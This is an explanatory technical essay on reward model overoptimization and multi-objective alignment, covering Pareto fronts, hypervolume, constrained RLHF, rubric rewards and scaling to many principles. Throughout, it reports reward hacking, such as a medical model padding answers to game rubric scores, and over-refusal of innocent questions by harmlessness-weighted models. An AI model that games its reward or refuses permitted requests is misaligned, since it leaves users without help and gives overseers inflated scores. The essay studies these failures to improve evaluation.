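Unfamiliar responses, which the KL penalty is meant to limit, are one cause of reward model overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies the problem in DPO and similar methods, adds another cause: reward models pick up spurious correlations.

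### A ranking that reverses

Suppose the training reward equals d and the gold score is d(1 − 0.1d), with invented coefficients. The gold score peaks at 2.5, when d = 5. A method that stops at d = 8 has a 60% higher training reward than one that stops at d = 5, but its gold score is 1.6.

Suppose each method trains three models on two objectives. One model is balanced and gets 80% of these scores on both objectives. Each of the other two gets the full score on one objective and 20% on the other.

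| Model | Training rewards, d = 5 | Training rewards, d = 8 | Gold scores, d = 5 | Gold scores, d = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the first objective | 5, 1 | 8, 1.6 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1.6, 0.32 |
| Balanced | 4, 4 | 6.4, 6.4 | 2, 2 | 1.28, 1.28 |
| Favours the second objective | 1, 5 | 1.6, 8 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.32, 1.6 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 18 | 46.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The second method dominates the first at every weighting on training reward, but the ranking reverses on gold score. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently. With a = 1 and b = 0.383, which also put the peak at d = 5, the gold score drops only from about 1.9 to 1.6, but the ranking still reverses.

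Ichihara and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama to translate into Japanese. Measured with the training rewards, the model trained with plain GRPO covers a larger area from the reference point (0, 0) than the one trained with MO-GRPO, 0.54 compared with 0.46. But when GPT-4o-mini compared their translations with the starting model's, GRPO's mostly lost and MO-GRPO's mostly won.

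### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while the policy changed. Developers can instead use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and much smaller reward models.

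Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and gold scores rose. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far helped most. The gains diminished after three rounds for most variants, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant. Most results cover eight random seeds, but all the policies were small.

The fronts in *Rewarded soups* and the MAESTRO tests don't have this protection. Both used public reward models that stayed fixed throughout training.

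*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that image generators trained by existing methods soon began to exploit their reward models, whether they were trained on one reward or several. Human experts who labelled the failures found that each reward model led to a recognizably different kind of visual defect.

### Stopping points for combined rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the safe limit for each reward model changes when rewards are combined. Limits found for each model separately may therefore not be safe when training on all of them together.

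They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured quality by averaging six other text metrics, half for overlap with the human reply and half for diversity. They chose these metrics because the average falls when either reward goes too high, and they don't claim that it models human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how such limits behave, but not how often real reward models have them.

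Moskovitz and colleagues first trained on each reward alone, which gave one limit per reward. They then fitted a surface to the quality score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at reward values that differed from the two separate limits. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

An extreme case shows why correlation matters. Suppose two reward models have the same flaw, such as a bias towards long answers, and quality is s(1 − 0.1s), where s is the sum of their scores. Training on one reward alone should stop when its score reaches 5, which gives a quality of 2.5. If both scores reach 5, the sum is 10 and quality is zero, so training on both should stop when each score reaches about 2.5.

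The proposed remedy is constrained RLHF. In its most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while each reward hits its limit exactly. Each reward has an adjustable multiplier, as in MOPO, but here the multiplier can become negative. Training then lowers a score that is above its limit.

Over five seeds, this version and one that only sets minimum scores produced better text than PPO with fixed weights. Limits 10% higher or lower worked less well, as did limits found one reward at a time. When training ran three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than fixed weights.

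All the versions need some access to the true measure of quality to find the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also needed this access. It used constrained RLHF with a single learned reward model and found the limit by plotting that model's scores against those of a gold model.

Training every weighting for the same number of steps can put underoptimized and overoptimized models on the same front. If the reward models have different limits, a model trained mostly on one reward may pass that reward's limit while a model trained mostly on the other is still improving.

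### What else can move a front

The compared models may be at different distances from the starting model even if they share the same KL penalty β. A specialist trained on one reward with β = 0.2 gets that reward at full weight. In a two-objective run, a conditioned policy that ignored its weights would get each reward at half weight on average. Lee and colleagues prove that such a policy needs β = 0.1 to respond to each reward as strongly as the specialist does.

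MAESTRO's fronts improved when Lee and colleagues lowered β in this way, but those runs also had a higher KL target. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the higher target. A higher target would probably raise training rewards even if the answers didn't improve.

Fronts drawn with training rewards could undervalue soups, because averaging can shorten the updates. On the invented curve, a specialist at d = 7 has a gold score of 2.1, while a soup at 71% of that distance has a higher gold score, 2.5, but a lower training reward. The same fronts could overvalue methods that lengthen the update after averaging.

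Response length is another possible cause, and Wolf and colleagues describe it as a common form of overoptimization. In the MAESTRO tests, the humour reward favours short, casual replies and the helpfulness reward favours thorough ones. A policy that only varied its response length with the weights might trace much of that front. Lee and colleagues limit responses to 128 tokens, which prevents extreme cases but still lets length vary a lot.

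Reward models used in training can share errors with each other and with the reward model used to check the results. If the reward models for two objectives have the same bias, exploiting it raises both scores and moves the measured front outward. A checking model trained on similar data may also give the resulting outputs high scores. If the errors of a training reward model and the checking model have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, a one-point gain that comes entirely from the training reward model's error will appear, on average, as a 0.6-point gain on the checking model.

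The method of normalization can change a ranking without any change in the models. For hypervolume, Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any compared method reaches on each objective. This makes the result depend on the worst baseline. Suppose two methods have one model each, and a weak baseline scores (0, 0):

| Model | Scores | Hypervolume | Hypervolume after adding a baseline at (0, −6) |
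| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First method | 4, 4 | 20.7 | 51.7 |
| Second method | 7, 2 | 18.5 | 69.3 |

The first method loses its lead if a bad baseline is added to the comparison. Fixing the reference point in advance, for example relative to the starting model, would avoid this.

Many experiments also use too few training runs to distinguish methods with similar scores. Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty from random variation but doesn't correct a flawed reward, because every run trains on the same reward. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soup on BeaverTails is several times the standard deviation across five seeds, so it is unlikely to be luck, but that doesn't mean MAESTRO's answers are better.

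Choosing the best checkpoint by training reward exaggerates results. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring one will be about 0.15 above their average score. Also, once overoptimization has begun, the checkpoint with the highest training reward is usually a late one, from after quality peaked.

Gao and colleagues work out what happens when a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of a selected response's lead that is real is then

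variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half the lead in reward reflects better quality, so quality still rises with the reward, but more slowly. Ordinary noise therefore can't explain why the gold score declines. The decline must have another cause, such as responses that the reward model systematically overrates.

### Which scores produced the published fronts

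The table compares the scores used in training with those used to measure the fronts. A "held-out" reward model is one that was not used in training.

| Experiment | Guide in training | Scorer for the front | KL divergence | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Rewarded soups*, language tasks | Public reward models | The same models | Not shown with the fronts | None shown with the fronts |
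| MODPO, safety, simulated labels | Labels from two gold models | The gold models | Plotted against each score | None beyond the gold models |
| MODPO, safety, human labels | Human preferences | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Same β for both methods | The two GPT judges |
| MODPO, question answering | Reward models fitted to the dataset | The same models | Plotted against each score | None |
| Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, re-run for the MAESTRO paper | Public reward models | The same models | Not shown with the fronts | Held-out reward models, for one pair of objectives |
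| MAESTRO | Public reward models | The same models | Not shown with the fronts | Held-out reward models, for one pair of objectives |

None of these fronts comes with human ratings of the trained models' responses. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among MODPO's limitations, but they went further than the others in reporting KL divergence. They argue that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily desirable if it takes a much larger KL divergence.

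They also tried to match their best-of-n baseline to MODPO by KL divergence, which gave n = 64 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the matching n was too large to run, so they used 128. Even an exact match might not have been fair, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. They advise against comparing different methods by KL.

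Zhou and colleagues left best-of-n out of the main comparison for question answering. They say it was an unfair oracle because it selected responses with the same reward models used to score the front. But multi-objective RLHF also used those reward models in training, and MODPO used one of them for its margin. Both methods could also benefit from the reward models' errors, though less directly than best-of-n.

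Using the same scorer for training and testing remains common. *MINT* (2026), a method for balancing two objectives, uses one frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score both objectives during training and in all evaluations. Every policy is scored the same way, but readers can't tell from the scores which policies have learned to exploit the scorer.

No study appears to have collected fronts from several published papers and rescored them with human judges. The closest is a test by Lee and colleagues, who rescored the responses from every method they compared, using held-out reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods that used reinforcement learning, although it trains by imitation. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the particular reward models it trained on.

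The test also exposed a flaw that affected every method. On Anthropic's assistant data, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model scored these refusals high, while the held-out one scored them low. Under the new scores, the half of each front with the most weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives, so raising that weight no longer increased harmlessness.

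BeaverTails doesn't show this effect because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is right. Lee and colleagues therefore regard it as the cleaner comparison. But a test made up only of harmful prompts can't detect a model that refuses too much.

### What a sound comparison needs

Researchers should score the final front with a scorer that they did not use in training or to choose checkpoints and settings. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter judge only for evaluation. One of its measures covers only the cases where the trained model's response gets a higher training reward than the starting model's, and counts how many of them the judge identifies as reward hacking. Computing this measure at each point on a front would show where the apparent gains are false.

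A fair test would also plot independent scores throughout training, because a single endpoint can't show whether a model has passed its peak. The plot should give each point's KL divergence and average response length. The prompts should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that an overly cautious model might refuse. Running several seeds and fixing the stopping rule in advance would remove most of the remaining influence of chance.

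Held-out reward models are an easy first check, but they may share errors with the originals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 judgments, so comparing two methods at 11 weightings on two objectives would take 8,800. Testing only the two ends and the middle would take 2,400, enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the invented example.

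## From two objectives to dozens of principles

Most published Pareto fronts cover two or three objectives, but written sets of principles for AI models contain many more. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with 31 principles, such as Concise, Ethical and Consistent Reasoning. If a developer scored about thirty principles separately, some methods for mapping trade-offs would require too much computation, and others would still run but give the developer very little information.

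### How fast the numbers grow

With m objectives and weights in steps of 1/k, there are (m + k − 1)! / (k! (m − 1)!) weightings. The table uses steps of 0.1. Its last column gives the expected number of undominated points among 1,000 points with random, independent scores.

| Objectives | Weightings | Undominated points out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 66 | 29 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 157 |
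| 10 | 92,378 | 765 |
| 30 | 635,745,396 | 1,000 |

At 24 GPU hours per run, the low end of the range used earlier, the grid for ten objectives would take 2.2 million GPU hours. The grid for thirty is also coarser than its size suggests. Each weighting divides only ten steps of weight among the principles, so at most ten principles can have positive weight, and the grid doesn't include equal weights for all thirty.

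Dominance stops being useful with many objectives because one model has to match or beat another on all of them. If scores are independent across objectives, one random point dominates another with probability 1/4 on two objectives and about one in a billion on thirty. Real scores are correlated, which makes dominance more common, but measurement noise makes it harder to detect. Suppose one model is truly worse than another on every objective, by one standard deviation of the noise in the measured difference. If the noise is independent across objectives, the measured scores show the dominance 71% of the time with two objectives and 0.6% with thirty.

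Hypervolume becomes harder to compute exactly as the number of objectives grows. A simple exact method divides score space at every model's score on every objective and adds up the volumes of the cells that some model dominates. With eleven models, there are up to 121 cells for two objectives and 26 billion for ten. Faster algorithms exist, but the worst-case running time of the known exact ones still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Random sampling gives an estimate with less computation.

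Hypervolume is also hard to interpret. A single model that scores 0.8 on every objective, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a hypervolume of 0.64 with two objectives and 0.001 with thirty. Raising every score to 0.9 increases the hypervolume by 27% with two objectives and multiplies it by 34 with thirty.

### What thirty principles do to each method

Rewarded soups would need thirty specialists, which would take 414 GPU hours to train at the 13.8 GPU hours per RLHF run in the MODPO safety test. Storing thirty adapters of 20 million parameters each takes little space. The averaging is a bigger worry, because the average of thirty equally long, orthogonal updates is only 18% as long as each update. Restoring the full length would require multiplying the average by 5.5, far more than the rescaling in the soup experiments described earlier.

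Multi-objective decoding avoids averaging parameters but needs thirty forward passes for every token.

A conditioned policy still needs only one training run, but it has to learn from a sample of the possible weightings. If training draws them uniformly, some objective gets more than half the weight in 75% of draws with three objectives, in 2% with ten, and in about one in 18 million with thirty. A user who cares mostly about one of thirty principles would be asking for behaviour that the model has almost never been trained on.

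The Chebyshev rule bases each update entirely on the principle with the largest weighted shortfall. If all the true shortfalls are equal and the measurements are noisy, the largest of thirty measurements will average about 2 standard deviations above the true value, compared with 0.6 for the larger of two, and the choice of principle will be random. One faulty reward model whose score can't rise can also prevent progress on all the other principles. If each reward model independently has a 5% chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one is 10% with two principles and 79% with thirty.

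PAMA avoids the separate backward pass for each objective that other gradient methods need. But it requires a response to beat expectations on every objective, and if it works on one response at a time, few will. With ten independent objectives, each beaten half the time, only one response in 1,024 would qualify. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, still takes little computation as objectives are added. But with thirty uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, each has a correlation of only 0.18 with the advantage, so the training signal for each principle is weak.

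### Tests with ten or more objectives

Zhong and colleagues extended their chat-style test of Panacea to ten styles, including sycophantic, concise and formal. Llama-3-8B itself generated the training answers, using prompts for each style. The weighted loss in the table is an average over all tested weightings, and lower is better.

| Styles | Weightings tested | Hypervolume: soups | Hypervolume: Panacea | Weighted loss: soups | Weighted loss: Panacea |
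| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Zhong and colleagues call the last row an order-of-magnitude improvement and see no sign of saturation. But the ratio grows mostly because there are more dimensions. A ratio of 12 in ten dimensions amounts to a factor of 1.28 per objective, the same as with four styles. Measured by weighted loss, Panacea's lead was 0.22 with four styles, 0.24 with five and 0.19 with ten. That is still a good result for one model, since its loss barely rose as styles were added.

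Each weighting in the test covers at most four of the ten styles, though, because the 715 weightings use steps of 0.25. The scores are losses on reference answers, not ratings of the models' own text.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each principle. He reports using 12 principles but lists 13, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy and conciseness. For each principle, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the better of two responses by that principle alone. A scalarization rule then combined the preference models' scores into a single reward, which was used to train the language model with PPO.

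He tried seven rules:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences
- the lowest score
- a softened version of the lowest score
- a lower quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the geometric mean
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores

With GPT-2-medium, all the methods of recombining preferences beat a baseline with a single preference model, and GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of them differed by no more than noise. Williams suggests that the benefit comes from splitting up the preferences rather than from how they are recombined.

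This suggests that a developer who wants a generally better model can start with the simplest rule. It doesn't show that the rules produce the same trade-offs, because the judge compared only the overall quality of the responses. One model could have been more factual and another more polite, and the two could still have tied.

The advantage of the multi-principle approach over a single preference model shrank as the models grew from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B, although crowdworkers still clearly preferred the multi-principle version of the largest model. Williams warns that the benefit may be smaller for frontier models.

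The fitted weights also revealed a problem with the human data. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. With separate scores, a developer can see this and change the weight without collecting new feedback.

A method can use a reward model with many outputs without trading them all off. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used one with 19 outputs, but trained on equally weighted pairs of them and measured five.

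### Checklists as rewards

Much of the recent work with many criteria uses rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own checklist and uses a language model to score responses against it. The model either scores each criterion separately, and the scores are combined in a weighted sum, or gives one overall score based on the whole checklist. Neither version produces a Pareto front, since the developer fixes the weights and gets one model.

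When a reward sums a long checklist, a response can easily make up for a serious failure with points from other items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used an AI judge to score coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

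| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the summed reward answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. The incentive was visible before training, because adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

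ProRubric addresses this by sorting the criteria into two to five groups and rewarding a group only if all of its criteria are met. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its reward. Suppose a group has three independent criteria, which the model meets 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. Raising any one of these rates by ten percentage points would increase the expected reward equally under an equally weighted sum, but under the group rule the increase is 0.081 for the hard criterion and 0.009 for an easy one.

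Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Even with ProRubric, the model scored well below its untrained score, so the choice of aggregation explains only part of the loss.

As with reward models on different scales, equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much higher a judge scores responses that meet a criterion than those that don't, and show that this gap multiplies the criterion's weight.

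With Mistral-7B as the judge, correcting the scores by dividing each one by its gap lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though the correction used the true labels. One reason is that dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. A criterion that the judge can barely assess then gets as much influence as one it assesses well. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

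### Merging and selecting principles

If several principles nearly always agree, a developer can keep one of them. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) combines this pruning with a search for a small portfolio of models. The models are chosen so that, for any weighting, at least one comes close to the best attainable weighted total.

The search skips training runs that provably can't improve much on an existing model. At a weighting halfway between two others, the best attainable total can't exceed the average of the best totals at those two. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the limit is 0.7. If an existing model scores 0.68 at the halfway weighting, a new run could add at most 0.02, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

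They applied this to 19 reward scores, keeping four that overlapped little. Their grid over those four had 14,911 weightings, but they trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. When they tested the five on weightings over all 19 scores, the worst shortfall grew only moderately. Their guaranteed limit on portfolio size still grows exponentially with the number of objectives, unless each user cares mainly about a few.

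A small shortfall in the weighted total can hide the complete loss of a minor principle. With thirty equally weighted principles scored from 0 to 1, lowering one score from 1 to 0 reduces the total by 0.033. A portfolio guaranteed to come within 5% of a total of 0.8 can fall short by 0.04, which is enough for that principle's score to drop to 0.

Merging also assumes that principles correlated in ordinary data stay correlated in the cases that matter. Two principles may agree on 99% of prompts but conflict on the 1% that someone wrote the second principle to handle. Training can also break a correlation if the model finds responses that satisfy only the principle the developer kept.

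A related shortcut is to judge fewer criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt at each training step, so judging thirty criteria with one request each would take 7,680 requests. They treated criteria like exam questions, each with a difficulty and a power to distinguish good responses from bad ones, and judged the most informative first. When they used half the criteria, the average score across four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training that judged every criterion.

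One method assumes all the criteria measure one shared quality, so a better response is more likely to meet each of them. This assumption fails when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A principle that has little to do with the rest may also look uninformative, so the judge may rarely check it.

### Letting the prompt set the weights

The 19 scores that Kim and colleagues used come from ArmoRM, a reward model built to avoid fixed weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts ratings for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small gating network then uses the prompt to assign weights that sum to one. Safety can therefore have a large weight for a dangerous request and almost none for a maths problem.

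Most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. Merging principles by correlation is also risky for this reason, since two scores may agree only because both reward length.

ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The single-score reward model whose network it reused scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3.

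The gating network learns its weights from pooled preference data, on the assumption that past choices reflect how much each objective should count. A principle that matters to few annotators, or that rarely decided a choice in the data, will get little weight. The weights also depend only on the prompt, so if a harmless question gets a dangerous answer, the safety score may be low but have little effect on the total reward.

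### Floors for some principles

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a weighted sum lets gains in user satisfaction offset violations of safety, legality or privacy, and points to constraints or a strict order of priority instead. A strict order fully protects the top principle, but the principles at the bottom matter only when responses tie on every principle above them, which almost never happens with continuous scores.

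Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, put a limit of this kind on a list of 167 questions. The questions belong to 40 dimensions under three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A dimension gets its lowest grade, or −1 if the response fails a yes-or-no check. Each principle's score s is the average of its dimensions, and the reward is

min( s_harmless, (s_helpful + s_honest + s_harmless) / 3 ).

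An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness gets a reward of −0.5, although its average score is 0.43. But averaging within harmlessness weakens this protection. If harmlessness had ten dimensions, and an answer scored 1 on nine of them and −1 on the other, its harmlessness score would be 0.8, and the violation would lower the reward only slightly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), a safety method for AI agents, penalizes only the dimension that contains the broken rule, so high scores on other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

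Setting a floor for every principle works only if the model can meet them all at once. If each response has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of thirty floors, only 4% of responses meet all of them. With eight responses per prompt, 71% of groups would contain no response that qualifies. If failing any floor means zero reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce in those groups. Using only a few floors avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which principles get one, and the others are still traded off against each other in the weighted sum.

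### Principles as text

SALMON's reward model takes the principles as text together with the response and returns one score, rather than combining thirty separate scores. During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues sampled three principles for each prompt, choosing the ethical one more often for adversarial prompts. Earlier work on Constitutional AI sampled a single principle per comparison. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) considers averaging over all the principles but calls this computationally intensive.

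Sampling a few principles per prompt saves work, but conflicts between particular principles rarely come up. If three of 30 principles are drawn uniformly at random for each prompt, a given principle appears in 10% of prompts and a given pair in 0.7%. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about 8 to 15 sampled principles and revise its answer. If 15 of 30 principles were sampled, a given pair would appear in 24% of prompts.

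SALMON labels each pair of responses in its reward model's training data according to the sampled principle that most strongly favors one of them. A minor principle that clearly favors one response can therefore outweigh several that weakly favor the other.

A drawback of stating principles in text is that no list of weights shows how they trade off. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by writing priorities into the text. *RewardAnything* (2025) found that just listing several objectives could confuse a reward model, while rules such as preferring the shorter of two accurate answers brought the largest gains.

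### Who needs the whole front?

A developer who releases one model needs to choose one trade-off and justify it. Training at all 635 million weightings would add little to that justification. Raising one principle's weight at a time from the chosen weighting takes thirty runs and shows how much each increase worsens results on the other principles near that point.

A service with many kinds of user has more reason to offer several models, but its users can't be expected to state thirty weights, and even two are difficult. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They suggest offering a small portfolio of models as presets. With five models, a user could find a favourite in four side-by-side comparisons, without giving any weights.
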